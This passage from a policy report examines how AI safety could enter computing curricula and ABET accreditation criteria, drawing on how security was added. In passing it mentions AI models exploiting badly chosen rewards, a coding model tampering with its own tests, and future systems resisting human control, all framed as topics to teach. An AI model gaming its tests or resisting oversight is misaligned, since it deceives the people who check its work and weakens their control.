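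Three cases cannot prove much, but they follow the same pattern. Security and parallel computing affected programs that ordinary graduates would write, and department chairs asked for both. Computational science was useful mainly to students entering particular fields. This suggests that the stronger argument for teaching AI safety is that every programmer who uses AI agents needs some of it, rather than that it prepares students for specialist jobs. It also suggests that advocates should find out what department chairs think before they ask a committee for hours.

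### The arithmetic for AI safety

CS2023's chapter on artificial intelligence has a unit called "Applications and Societal Impact", where a teacher could discuss AI safety. None of the chapter's 12 units has safety or alignment in its title.

Suppose a committee wanted to teach every student ten essentials of AI safety, with 24 minutes for each. This would take four hours, a little more than a week of an ordinary course, and raise the core from 270 hours to 274. A department might easily fit in the extra time, but the committee probably could not add it, because advocates of other subjects would ask for more time too. To keep the total at 270, the committee would have to cut four hours of other material.

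| Hours for AI safety | Core if nothing goes | One way to stay at 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | Cut a sixth of the 12 core hours on artificial intelligence |
| 4 | 274 | Cut all core hours on graphics |
| 6 | 276 | Cut all core hours on software engineering |
| 12 | 282 | Cut all core hours on operating systems and graphics |

Cutting every area in proportion would be impractical, though it sounds fairer, because committees allot time to topics. To make room for four more hours, mathematics would lose about 49 minutes of its 55 hours, introductory software development 38 minutes of its 43 hours, and security about five minutes of its six hours. A committee would have to decide which security topic to rush to save those five minutes. A more realistic model is the 2008 edition, where security's extra hours in networking came from one unit on the web.

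Larger changes do happen over time. Architecture, operating systems and networking had 69 core hours between them in 2008. In CS2023 they have 24, and systems fundamentals and parallel computing, two newer areas that took over some of their topics, have 27. The group therefore lost about 18 hours in 15 years. Artificial intelligence gained only two hours in the same period, going from 10 to 12, even though the field changed enormously. Social and professional topics also gained two, going from 16 to 18.

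Judging by those figures, an advocate should ask for two to four hours. Security started with three. A request for six would give a new subject as many hours as security, which took two decades to reach that number, and would invite opposition from specialists in every area that might lose time. Two hours would be enough for one lecture on why models exploit badly chosen goals and another on testing an AI agent and limiting what it may do. Students would learn enough to recognise the problem at work, though not enough to do alignment research.

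A less demanding request is for KA core hours. These do not count toward the 270, so adding ten of them for AI safety takes no required time from other subjects. However, they reach only students whose departments choose to teach AI in depth. They would still give textbook authors and teachers an outline to work from, which might make it easier to argue for required core hours ten years later.

### Three places it could enter

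AI safety could become an area of its own, a unit within artificial intelligence, or a set of topics within security and professional practice.

An area of its own would make AI safety most visible, because it would have a dedicated committee and people outside computing could point to it. In CS2013 each area's committee included at least three members of the steering committee, so AI safety would gain allies among those who allot the hours. An area could also hold topics that fit badly elsewhere, such as safety in organisations. But security and parallel computing each had 14 or 15 scattered core hours before they became areas, and AI safety has no named core unit. The 2008 task force postponed new areas even for subjects with that many hours. A committee that created an AI safety area with two core hours would also have to explain why accessibility didn't deserve one.

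A unit within artificial intelligence would need less agreement. AI teachers already know how training works, and students who have just learned to train a model can easily see why it might exploit its reward. A two-hour unit could include an exercise where students train a small program to maximise a score and watch it find a loophole. The AI chapter already has a heading under which teachers are to consider recent advances, so a department need not wait for a new edition. The main objection comes from AI teachers, who have 12 core hours to cover 12 units. The new unit would compete with search, logic and machine learning for those hours, and a committee short of time might reduce it to a paragraph on ethics.

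Spreading the topics across subjects would suit the ones about ordinary software. Security teachers could cover permissions for AI agents when they teach least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. The "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" area has 18 core hours, as many as AI and security combined, and could cover accidents, responsibility and the pressure to release a product early. The chapters on algorithms, databases and programming languages also each have a unit on society and ethics. But reward hacking fits neither security nor ethics. A student would need some machine learning to understand it, and might take the ethics course before the AI course.

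The best first request looks like a safety unit in the AI area, along with a list of related topics in security, software engineering and professional practice, modelled on the list for security in CS2013. AI teachers could then explain the central idea, and teachers in other areas could cover its consequences. If those teachers used the listed topics, the next committee would have evidence for making AI safety its own area. The AI unit would remain even if they didn't.

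This recommendation is weaker for people who worry mainly about extreme risks. A two-hour AI unit would probably focus on present systems, and could easily omit the possibility that future systems will resist human control. A separate area would allow more time for that debate. But few committees will require every student to study a question that experts disagree about so widely, and an elective is a better place for it until experts agree more.

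### When the next chance comes

An edition before 2033 is possible, but advocates should not rely on it. The 2008 task force wrote that updating the curriculum once a decade had become "unworkable" and that the societies had set up a joint group to revise parts of it continually. The next complete edition after 2013 still took ten years, so the "Living Curriculum" task force may not speed up revision either.

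If the societies do hold an interim review, it would probably resemble the one in 2008. They had promised in 2001 to revisit the curriculum after about five years, but the revision came out after seven. The reviewers added hours for security within existing areas but left any new area to the next full edition. Such a review would therefore be a suitable place to request an AI safety unit, but not a whole new area.

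The committee for a full edition in 2033 could survey department chairs when it starts work in about 2030, as the CS2013 committee did in the fall of 2010. If as few reply as in 2010, 20 chairs asking for AI safety would make up a tenth of the replies, though the committee might discount them if it noticed an organised campaign.

The last hurdle is a survey of educators. For CS2023, ACM surveyed them on the core topics in July and August 2023, less than six months before the societies finished the edition. Most educators answering the next survey will not be AI specialists, and they will have a full list of topics to consider. They would need to recognise an AI safety topic from a line or two of description and believe that their colleagues could teach it. Short, tested lessons that departments can borrow before 2033 would probably help more than another report on the subject's importance.

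## Getting the subject into accreditation criteria

ABET's criteria matter more than core hours because a program that fails to meet them can lose its accreditation. Security entered those criteria in stages between 2016 and 2019. The same committees are now considering artificial intelligence, and a department could satisfy the wording they have chosen so far without teaching any AI safety.

### How ABET adopts a criterion

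A new criterion usually takes about two years to get from its first public vote to the first reviews that apply it, and the drafting comes before that. Program criteria normally start with one of ABET's member societies, as CSAB explains, while ABET has its commissions develop the general criteria. In computing the distinction matters little, because CSAB and CAC have a joint criteria committee. The steps are:

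1. ABET names a lead society for the discipline. CSAB leads for seven, including computer science, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.
2. A subcommittee writes a draft.
3. CAC votes on the draft at its July meeting.
4. CAD holds a "first reading", usually in the fall. A vote in favour releases the text for public comment but does not adopt it.
5. The public has at least 180 days to comment. In both the cybersecurity and the AI cases the deadline was 15 June.
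6. A few programs may volunteer for a pilot review under the draft.
7. CAC considers the comments and votes again in July, and CAD takes the final vote that fall.
8. Reviewers apply the criterion from the following fall.

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2024) included a proposal, then open for comment, to change the general criteria so that every program must have a comprehensive project. CSAB (2025) reported that CAD approved the change on 24 October 2025, for reviews starting in fall 2026. The process took two years, even though many departments had nothing to change because the computer science criteria already required a major project.

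An accredited program also does not have to show that it meets a new criterion until its next ABET review, and reviews normally happen every six years. If a general criterion took effect in fall 2028, some programs might not be reviewed under it until 2033–34.

### How security got in

ABET first required security in software engineering degrees, adding it to their program criteria from the 2016–17 review cycle. Researchers later studied how the programs responded. The change did not affect computer science degrees, because ABET's engineering commission reviews software engineering and a different commission reviews computer science.

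The program criteria in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2018-2019* also required "security of information systems" in information systems degrees and "information assurance and security" in information technology degrees. The program criteria for computer science had no such requirement.

Until late 2018, ABET reviewed degrees in cybersecurity itself under its general criteria alone. These asked for a year of study in the discipline "associated with the program", but ABET had not set out what a cybersecurity program should contain.

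CSAB formed a committee in March 2016 to write accreditation criteria for cybersecurity programs. According to ABET, the committee worked mainly from a draft by volunteers in the Cyber Education Project. CAC approved the committee's version in July 2017, and CAD released it for comment on 7 August. CAD took the final vote on 2 November 2018, after what CSAB called "more than four years of extensive work", which must include the volunteers' work from 2014 on.

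ABET approached several programs about a pilot, and four volunteered: the US Air Force Academy, the US Naval Academy, Towson University in Maryland and Southeast Missouri State University. They had to request a review by January 2017, six months before CAC had approved any draft, so they prepared for criteria the committee was still rewriting. All four earned accreditation. It probably helped that two were military academies, which had their own reasons to train security specialists and little need to worry about recruiting students.

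ABET gave two reasons for the new criteria. CAC wanted to establish cybersecurity as an academic discipline, and its chair, John Schnase of NASA, said the criteria would help with the skills shortage. ABET also noted that CSEC2017 described aspects of security education without defining an undergraduate program.

The version of the criteria that CAD released in August 2017 had six subject areas and five crosscutting concepts. The criteria now in force have eight areas, with the same names as those in CSEC2017, and add systems thinking to the concepts. The task force published CSEC2017 during the comment period, so the committee most likely revised its list to match. It could borrow the area names and a one-line description of each because another body had already agreed on them.

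The general criteria affected far more students. For years they listed security only among the things graduates should understand, alongside ethics and law. On 20 October 2017 CAD approved a complete revision, Version 2.0, which made secure computing a separate topic. Programs could choose the revision for reviews in 2018–19 and had to use it from 2019–20.

| Reviews | What the general criteria said about security |
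|---|---|
| Until 2018–19 | "An understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities" |
| From 2019–20 | "Principles and practices for secure computing" |
| 2026–27 | "Principles and practices of security and privacy in computing" |

The older wording of the accreditation criteria described what students should understand, so a department could cover security in one session of an ethics course. Version 2.0 made security part of the required computing coursework.

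After the general criteria covered security, some program criteria said less about it. In ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, the information systems criteria no longer mention security, and the information technology criteria mention it only in the phrase "secure computing technologies". The computer science criteria still don't list it. They require at least 40 credit hours, with "substantial coverage" of subjects such as algorithms and "exposure" to others such as operating systems and networking. Under ABET's criteria, computer science departments therefore have to teach security only because of a single line in the general criteria.

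### How AI is getting in

In October 2024 ABET's Board of Delegates made CSAB the lead society for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning. At the time CSAB had no expected date for the criteria. CAD released a draft for comment on 24 October 2025, and CAC approved a revised version in July 2026.

CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* gives the revised text. It differs from the 2025 draft in several ways:

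| | October 2025 draft | July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What graduates can do with AI-based solutions | Design and implement them | Design, implement and evaluate them |
| Minimum coursework | 42 credit hours in AI | 42 credit hours in AI and computing |
| Topic closest to AI safety | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
| Systems topic | Architecture and infrastructure | The same, plus workflows and "AI/MLOps", the work of running models after release |
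| Major project | Listed separately | Omitted, since the general criteria now require one |

CSAB did not explain these changes when it announced the vote. Adding "secure" brings in AI security, which the first draft had left out. Adding "evaluate" could matter for AI safety, because testing how a system behaves is a large part of the field. But a department could also meet that requirement by measuring how often a model's predictions are correct.

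CAD was due to take the final vote on 6 November 2026. Neither ABET nor CSAB seems to have published the result by late November, so it is unclear whether the criteria passed. If they did, ABET will apply them from the 2027–28 review cycle.

The change to the general criteria is a year behind. CAC has proposed adding "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the first item in the list of required computing topics, which covers the techniques, skills and tools necessary for computing practice. CSAB (2026) announced a year of comment and final action in fall 2027, but CAD first had to agree to release the text, also on 6 November. If ABET follows its usual schedule, the first reviews under the new wording would begin in fall 2028.

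The same package would change the faculty criterion. ABET already requires a program's teachers to be able to cover the whole curriculum between them. The new version would also give them the responsibility and authority to update the curriculum, and would require those mainly in charge of it to be suitably qualified. A department that added AI topics would need someone competent to keep them current.

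### The proposal that CSAB stopped

CSAB had earlier proposed requiring much more AI in ordinary computer science degrees. The proposal, which was out for comment in the fall of 2024, would have required "substantial coverage" of software engineering and artificial intelligence, and "exposure" to specialized platforms, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing (CSAB, 2025). On 1 February 2025 CSAB's board voted not to advance any of these changes.

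The only reason CSAB gave was that its board had carefully reviewed the public feedback. It did not say who had objected or to what. Two features of the proposal may explain the objections. It would have added six subjects at once, so a department that had no objection to AI might still have opposed the package because of graphics or sustainable computing. It would also have required "substantial coverage" of AI, a level ABET reserves for subjects at the center of the discipline, and a small department with one AI specialist or none might have had to hire.

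CSAB's next proposal for computer science fits the view that departments disliked long lists of required subjects. The July 2026 text replaces "substantial coverage" and "exposure to" and adds no requirement for AI. CSAB said a similar change for two-year degrees in information technology was meant to give programs more flexibility. This evidence does not prove what commenters wrote in 2025, nor does it show that they thought AI unimportant.

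The board also voted early, a little over three months after the proposal appeared, while ABET's website was still accepting comments. Supporters who planned to write in the spring were too late to influence the vote. Supporters of any proposal would do better to comment in its first weeks, because the lead society can withdraw it at any time.

Security got one line in the general criteria, with no required hours, and never had "substantial coverage" in computer science degrees. CSAB's current proposal for AI takes the same form.

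### Comparing the two timetables

| Step | Security | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Committee or lead society in place for the new degrees | March 2016 | October 2024 |
| First reading of program criteria | August 2017 | October 2025 |
| Final vote on program criteria | November 2018 | Due November 2026 |
| First regular reviews under them | 2019–20 | 2027–28 |
| Final vote on the general criteria | October 2017 | Due fall 2027 |
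| All programs reviewed under the new general criteria | From 2019–20 | From 2028–29 at the earliest |

Program criteria for security took two years and eight months from CSAB's first committee to the final vote, or four years and four months from the start of the Cyber Education Project. For AI, the stage from first committee to final vote should take about two years.

AI had several advantages. CSAB could reuse the structure of its existing criteria for cybersecurity and data science. Universities had also taught AI for decades, so nobody had to persuade the committee that search, logic and machine learning belonged on the list, whereas the Cyber Education Project had spent two years on that kind of question.

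AI safety has neither advantage. If advocates wanted criteria for whole degrees in AI safety, the four years that cybersecurity took would be a better estimate, and there would have to be such degrees to accredit. Adding a few words to criteria that CSAB is already revising could take as little as two years.

CAD approved the general requirement on security a year before the criteria for cybersecurity degrees, but for AI it is taking up the specialised degrees first. This order could help AI safety, because people commenting on the general criteria can draw on whatever the committee learned from arguing about "responsible AI". It could also hurt, because members who have just agreed on that phrase may not want to reconsider it.

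### Reading the AI wording as an evaluator

Program evaluators are volunteers, often professors from other universities, who compare programs with the criteria. Even an evaluator who thinks a department should teach alignment can report a shortcoming only if the criteria require something the department has not covered. Drafters can therefore test a proposed phrase by imagining different syllabuses and asking which ones an evaluator would have to accept.

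| Imagined AI degree | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Six lectures on fairness, privacy law and codes of conduct | Passes | Doubtful, because it includes nothing on security |
| The same lectures and a laboratory class on prompt injection | Passes | Passes |
| A general course on network security, and an ethics course with two cases about AI | Probably passes | Depends on whether the evaluator accepts network security as "secure AI" |
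| A full course on alignment, covering reward hacking, interpretability and testing | Probably passes | Doubtful, because it includes nothing on attackers |

The first three programs teach no AI safety, and any of them might satisfy the committee's latest wording after a small change or a sympathetic reading. The fourth teaches more AI safety than nearly any existing degree, but it is among the most likely to have trouble meeting the wording, because its students might learn how a coding model comes to tamper with its tests without ever studying an attack from outside.

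The department in the third row could also cite ABET's rule that a program need satisfy overlapping requirements only once. It already teaches security to meet the general criteria, and might argue that the same course satisfies the word "secure". An evaluator could reply that the criterion concerns secure AI, not secure networks. The wording slightly favors the evaluator, but not by enough to predict the outcome.

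A planned degree shows how this could work. St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri S&T will soon offer the state's first undergraduate degree in artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the university plans to start the degree in fall 2027, subject to state approval, and expects 110 students within five years. The degree includes machine learning, cybersecurity, responsible AI practices and the "societal effects of emerging technologies". Based on that description, it would have a good case for accreditation under the July 2026 wording if the university applied. The description does not mention alignment or testing AI systems for unintended behaviour. Teachers may well cover both, since a news story may not list everything in a degree, but ABET's criteria would not require them to.

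The proposed general criterion is even easier to satisfy. It is listed under techniques, skills and tools, which supports the narrow reading of "responsible use", in which students learn only to use AI tools properly in their own work. An evaluator would have no reason to ask about the AI systems that students might build. That question would at least come up if CAC had put AI under the item on the impacts of computing.

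The security line is just as vague, since it doesn't mention cryptography, access control or any other topic. But most computing professors have a similar idea of what an introduction to security contains, and an evaluator can check CSEC2017 or the security chapter of CS2023. Vague wording works less well for responsible AI because the profession hasn't agreed on the content. An evaluator who works on fairness would expect different lectures from one who works on alignment.

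### Wording that would require AI safety

ABET's criteria can be quite specific. Those for data science degrees name "algorithmic fairness", and those for cybersecurity degrees describe each of the eight areas in a line. A phrase on AI safety would not look out of place, so advocates can reasonably ask for one. They could propose several versions, with different chances of success:

- Adding "safe" to the list, to give "secure, safe, ethical, and responsible AI". This costs one word and would be easy to accept, but a department could meet it with a class on chatbots that refuse dangerous questions.
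- Naming the problem, for example "methods for detecting and preventing unintended behavior in AI systems". All of the first three imagined degrees would have to add something, and a lesson on reward hacking would clearly count.
- Changing "responsible use" in the general criteria to "responsible development and use". This would not require any AI safety, but it would make students' own AI systems part of the subject, and a teacher could count a lesson on alignment toward it.

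Naming the problem in the criteria would improve teaching the most, because evaluators could enforce it, but it would also meet the most resistance. ABET states that its criteria "do not prescribe specific courses", and committee members may feel that an item about unintended behaviour comes close to prescribing a lecture. A more practical objection is that a college where nobody can teach the topic would risk one finding for the missing topic and another, under the faculty criterion, for the missing expertise. Small colleges would have good reason to oppose the change, as some may have opposed the computer science proposal in 2024.

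Advocates could respond with a short, tested lesson, which would also help them with the next model curriculum. They should have it ready before asking for AI safety to be added to the criteria, because the comment period is short.

The timetable also favors the general criteria over the AI degree criteria. If CAD approved the AI degree criteria in November 2026, an amendment could have its first reading in fall 2027 at the earliest, its final vote in fall 2028, and its first reviews in fall 2029. The general criteria are open for comment now if CAD released them, and comments will probably close around June 2027, judging by the last two comment deadlines for new degree criteria. The general criteria also apply to more than 600 programs, whereas few AI degrees exist yet. The best use of the next few months is therefore a comment asking for "development and use", with a sentence defining the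 phrase. The change is small, so CAC might accept the broader wording without starting again.

ABET has no rule against such a request. ABET says in its statement on AI that its commissions may add AI topics to the general or program criteria where those topics suit the discipline.

### The Education Department's new rule

Federal politics could still make ABET reluctant to add requirements. On 30 October 2026 the US Department of Education published a rule on accreditors that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the department had made "no substantive changes" to its August draft.

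The rule governs the accreditors that the department recognises, whose approval gives colleges access to federal student aid. ABET is recognised by the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), a private body. CHEA's *Recognition Decision Summary* (2019) lists it as a programmatic accreditor, meaning one that reviews individual degrees. CHEA explains that some accreditors cannot apply for federal recognition, because their approval does not give access to federal funds, and that others choose not to apply. ABET appears to belong to one of these groups, since federal student aid does not depend on its accreditation. If so, the rule does not bind it.

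The rule would matter a great deal if ABET did hold federal recognition or applied for it. Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes provisions that conflict with the way ABET works:

- Related trade or professional associations may not choose the members of an accreditor's decision-making body. The members of CAD represent such societies.
- An accreditor may not share staff, offices or information technology with a related association.
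- An accreditor may not restrict entry to an occupation, for example by raising the standard or cost of the required education in a way that may benefit a related association. To do so, it must give the department "clear and convincing evidence" that the public needs the restriction.

The last of these provisions directly affects new subjects. Two hours on AI safety within the existing 30 credit hours would hardly raise the cost of a degree, and programmers do not need an accredited degree to work. But a critic could call the hours a higher standard, and the societies would struggle to produce strong evidence of the benefit because few colleges have taught the subject. Some accreditors are exempt from the rule on choosing members, and Duane Morris notes doubts about whether parts of the rule exceed the department's legal powers, so the courts may narrow the rule.

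An earlier draft would have gone further by barring professors from voting on standards that applied to their own universities, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, writing in June. ABET relies on professors as volunteers, so such a limit would have left many of its committee seats empty.

These conditions give ABET a good reason to stay outside the federal system, and other accreditors are leaving it. AACRAO's *Three Programmatic Accreditors Drop Federal Recognition Amid Trump's Accreditation Overhaul* reports that experts expected the departures to have little practical effect on students. The reasons given for one departure included the cost of recognition and a preference for CHEA.

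However, political pressure can influence ABET even when it has no legal duty to act. ABET (2024) announced in October 2024 that its governing bodies had approved new criteria on diversity, equity and inclusion across all four commissions. By February 2025, its board of directors had removed every reference to the subject. In an email that Inside Higher Ed obtained, ABET officials cited "the heightened scrutiny of higher education and accreditation", including recent federal directives. The board took about four months, less than the ordinary comment period for adding a criterion.

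CSAB's board dropped the computer science proposal in the same winter, but no public evidence connects the two decisions. AI safety is also a less obvious political target than diversity was, since members of both parties have backed bills on AI research and education. Still, the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025, which might make a cautious committee wary of the term. That is another reason for the criteria to name a specific problem instead of "AI safety". An item on unintended behaviour in AI systems would require much the same lessons, and a future board would find it harder to dismiss as politics.

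## Checking that the requirement is taught

Since the 2019–20 review cycle, ABET has expected every accredited computing program to cover secure computing. It is harder to find out whether students now learn more security than before. Nearly everyone who has looked into this has relied on college catalogues, which are public and easy to search but contain only what departments chose to write down.

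### Counting required courses

In April 2016 CloudPassage, a San Francisco company that sold cloud security, published a count of required security courses at 121 American computer science and engineering programs, which it chose from three published rankings. Security Magazine summarised the results in *U.S. Universities Failing in Cybersecurity Education* (2016). None of the top ten programs required a security course, and three of them did not offer one, according to Dark Reading's *Top US Undergraduate Computer Science Programs Skip Cybersecurity Classes*. The University of Michigan was the only university in the top 36 with a requirement. The University of Alabama, which was not listed in either of the two American rankings among the three, required the most, with four courses for a computer science degree according to Security Magazine.

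CloudPassage had a commercial interest in the results, which it announced along with an offer of free accounts on its own product for computer science departments. It also counted only whole courses, so a department that taught buffer overflows thoroughly, but only in its programming classes, would have scored zero.

Christine Fossaceca, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used a looser rule. She and two interns read the computer science curricula of more than 100 American universities from the 2017 US News rankings and looked for the word "security" in the course descriptions. *Proposed College Curriculum Changes for Producing Secure Developers* reports that 97 percent of the programs had at least one such course and 31 percent required one. She decided the word was too ambiguous to rely on, because it could refer to cryptography, privacy, forensics or government policy. A student could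 therefore meet some of these requirements without learning to write a safe program.

Jack Cable has published the only repeated count of computer science departments that don't require a security course. As a student in 2019, he wrote in the Harvard Business Review that 23 of the top 24 American departments let their majors graduate without one. In January 2024, as an adviser at the federal agency CISA, he reported in *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* (Cable, 2024) that the number was still 23, but he did not explain how he had checked. Nobody seems to have published a later count, so the number at the end of 2026 is unknown.

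Cable's two counts, from before and after ABET revised its general criteria, show no change. But they cover departments with strong reputations, which are probably the least likely to alter a degree to satisfy an accreditor. Less well-known departments that depend on ABET's approval are a better place to look for an effect.

### Software engineering six years after the change

ABET began requiring security in software engineering degrees with the 2016–17 reviews. For *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Software Engineering* (Schilling, 2023), Walter Schilling, a professor at the Milwaukee School of Engineering, read the catalogue entries of all 37 accredited bachelor's programs in the field in the United States, which enrolled about 8,500 students.

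He first looked for a required course whose title or description clearly focused on security. If he found none, he read the descriptions of all the program's courses for security topics. He found a required course in 49 percent of programs and security topics in other courses in 30 percent. That leaves about 21 percent, or eight programs, with no sign of security in their catalogues.

Most usefully, Schilling did the same for three older subjects that the criterion also requires. He also compared the words used in the course descriptions.

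| Subject | Programs with a course devoted to it | Descriptions compared | Times the commonest word appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 49 percent | 18 | 9 |
| Requirements analysis (working out what the software must do) | 53 percent | 20 | 33 |
| Verification (testing and checking) | Most | 20 | 37 |
| Design and construction | 32 of 37 | 32 | 32 |

Security and requirements analysis had dedicated courses about equally often, but eight of the 37 programs did not mention security anywhere, while all but one clearly mentioned requirements analysis somewhere before the final project. The word counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that verification teachers describe their courses in similar terms and that security teachers do not. The titles of the security courses ranged from "Engineering Secure Software Systems" to "Introduction to Cybersecurity", a course that might have little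 to do with building software.

Schilling acknowledges that his picture may be too pessimistic, because catalogues go out of date, teachers add topics without changing the description, and ABET's evaluators read a much fuller report that the department writes about itself. He replies that the same limits apply to the other three subjects, where he found no such gap. This answer is good but incomplete, because security was the newest subject. If universities are slow to revise their catalogues, the descriptions would be more likely to omit security than testing, even where both are taught.

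By the time Schilling finished his study, six yearly rounds of reviews had taken place under the new criterion. Most of the eight programs had therefore presumably satisfied an evaluator, but the study cannot show whether they did so with evidence that the public cannot see or with very little evidence. It also cannot show how much effect the criterion had, because Schilling had no comparable count from before 2016.

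A related talk, *Security Coverage in ABET Accredited Software Engineering and Computer Science Programs*, extended the method to 39 of the country's 359 accredited computer science programs. The slides describe the 39 as "somewhat 'randomly' selected". The talk concluded that, across the two fields together, a considerable number of programs had no security topics that a reader could identify from the catalogue. It gave no separate percentage for computer science.

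### Colleges that chose to teach security

Programs vary even among the colleges that volunteered for inspection and hold the NSA's designation. *A Critical Review of Cybersecurity Education in the United States* (Crabb, Hundhausen and Gebremedhin, 2024) sampled 100 of the 377 designated colleges, aiming for two from each state. Half offered a bachelor's degree in cybersecurity. Others offered certificates, two-year degrees, minors or a security track within another degree.

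The designation's rules allow wide variation in how much of a program is specific to security. At the time, a bachelor's program in cyber defense had to cover three foundational units, five core units (either technical or non-technical) and at least 14 of 56 optional ones. Crabb and colleagues calculated that a college could hold the designation with only 18 percent of its units specific to security if it filled its optional places with general computing topics, while another could reach about 95 percent. They found no college at either extreme, but the share of required credits in security courses also varied widely among the 75 programs where they could count it.

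Degrees with "cyber" in the name vary too. In *Cybersecurity Study Programs*, Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 101 universities in 24 countries, most of them near the top of international rankings, and found 45 such programs. They checked whether the core courses covered the three least technical areas of CSEC2017, and didn't count an area that got only a topic or two in an introductory course. Organizational security appeared in 25 programs, societal security in 12 and human security in six.

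Only five programs covered all three. Vykopal and colleagues conclude that these five cover all eight areas of CSEC2017, but they did not check the technical areas in the same way, so five is an upper limit. Most of the 45 programs were master's degrees lasting one or two years, and a survey of bachelor's degrees might find broader coverage.

### Why a requirement can change so little

In 2023 CISA began asking computer science teachers what stood in the way. Cable reports that they named three main obstacles at a workshop that September. Computing departments regard security as a specialty, like graphics. Few professors have any training in it, since they studied under the same system. And companies do not check for security knowledge when they hire programmers, so universities have little incentive to teach it.

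The last reason complicates the argument from unfilled jobs. Advertisements for specialists gave departments a good reason to open security degrees, but no reason to change the degree that ordinary programmers take. IT-ISAC, a group through which technology companies share information about threats, later asked in comments to CISA for computer science accreditation to put security into the syllabi of all related courses. Its members may well want that, but what they ask in job interviews will influence a department chair more.

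ABET's one line on security does not ensure that programs teach security, because it sets no course or hours. Four years after ABET added that line, the teachers at CISA's workshop proposed adding security to the accreditation criteria for computer science degrees. Either they did not know about the line in the general criteria or they thought it too weak to count.

Many departments also have no ABET-accredited computer science program. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI degrees, collected data from 569 American institutions that produce 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates. If 359 computer science programs are accredited, at least 210 of those institutions do not have an accredited one. The two counts are about three years apart, so this is a rough minimum.

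The evidence is less direct for the leading departments. Fossaceca found ABET accreditation at 94 percent of the top computer science schools, but she looked up universities, and ABET accredits individual degrees. A university with an accredited civil engineering degree would count even if its computer science department had never applied. Nobody seems to have published the share of Cable's 24 departments that have an accredited computer science degree. A department that already turns away most applicants gains little from accreditation.

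Vykopal and colleagues blame the gaps in master's degrees partly on a lack of time, which leads departments to put technical subjects first. The shortage must be greater in a general computing degree, where security has to share time with every other subject. Muzny and colleagues could not find a university that had documented applying the whole model computer science curriculum.

Defenders of the departments reply that catalogues miss security lessons inside other courses. At Carnegie Mellon University, for example, first-year students learn about buffer overflows in a required programming course. Fossaceca points out that the course presents this as program "correctness" rather than security, so a search for "security" would miss it. She recommends that other universities do the same.

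Teachers have plenty of material for such lessons. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (2024) covers about two dozen published studies, most of them about introductory undergraduate courses. But teachers who publish papers about their security lessons are probably unusual, so the studies do not show how common such lessons are.

The reply probably accounts for some of Schilling's eight programs and some of Cable's 23. It doesn't explain why the teachers at CISA's workshop, who know what happens in their own classrooms, also described security as an elective. CISA also wrote in its request for public comments that education often relegates security to an elective, and it asked for examples of universities that do better.

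### Whether teaching leads to safer software

No published study seems to show that requiring security in a degree leads to safer software. Researchers have also done little to compare ways of teaching security. Crabb and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on cybersecurity education from 2014 to 2023, and only eight compared two or more tools or methods. None of the 19 papers about course content tested one choice of topics against another.

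Experiments with programmers give some reason for doubt. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reviews several. In one, researchers asked 20 students to write code that stores passwords. They told half to store them securely and told the others that the study was about the usability of the programming tools. Students who understood the security concepts did not always produce a secure solution. In a follow-up, years of experience with the programming language made no significant difference, and copying and pasting code improved security. An experiment with 307 GitHub users did find that security differed with experience.

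Where programmers get their code may matter as much as their education. In a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. A short lesson on where to look things up might therefore do more good than a longer one on encryption theory, though nobody has tested this.

Interviews suggest why knowing about security doesn't always lead to secure code. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed undergraduate and graduate computer science students for *I Don't Know Too Much About It*. The students had little experience with standard security components, disagreed about who in a project is responsible for security, and tended to trust other people's code because it was convenient. Professional developers have many of the same attitudes, so it seems that graduates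 bring these habits to work and employers don't correct them.

In the Linux Foundation's *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey* (2024), 69 percent of professionals said they relied on experience on the job to learn security, although becoming familiar with the subject this way can take more than five years. Half named a lack of training as a major challenge. This is evidence that programmers want teaching, and it is reasonable to expect some benefit from providing it, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure anyone's code.

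ABET's review schedule could help researchers find out whether the requirement works. Because ABET reviews programs in different years, some departments had to show that they taught secure computing in 2019–20 and others not until about 2024–25. If the requirement works, code by graduates of the departments reviewed early should have improved first. The comparison would be difficult because some departments change before their review, employers own most of the code graduates write, and automatic checking tools and AI assistants also affect how many flaws reach the finished product. Student projects on public websites might be the best material available.

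### The same method applied to AI safety

Schilling's three classes would work for AI safety, but whoever sorts the degrees will have to read the catalogue entries carefully. According to the talk on his method, he usually found security topics by searching for the keyword. The table compares the results that searching and reading might give for six invented degrees, each with one relevant catalogue entry. The second column gives the result of searching for "safe", "safety" or "alignment", and the third gives the result of reading the entry for AI safety topics.

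| Invented catalogue entry | Keyword search | Reading for content |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Alignment of AI Systems (required): badly chosen rewards, testing, human oversight | Required course | Required course |
| Machine Learning (required): neural networks, reinforcement learning, reward hacking | No evidence | Topic in another course |
| Computing and Society (required): privacy, professional codes, bias, safe and responsible AI | Topic in another course | No evidence |
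| Safety-Critical Software (required): hazard analysis, failures in aircraft and medical devices | Required course | No evidence |
| Introduction to AI (required): search, planning, learning, current issues | No evidence | No evidence |
| AI Safety Seminar (elective): readings on alignment | No evidence, since electives do not count | No evidence, for the same reason |

The keyword search finds AI safety in three of the six degrees and the careful reading finds it in two, but only one degree appears in both results. Both methods could also miss AI safety in the introductory course, where a keen teacher might spend two weeks on alignment under "current issues".

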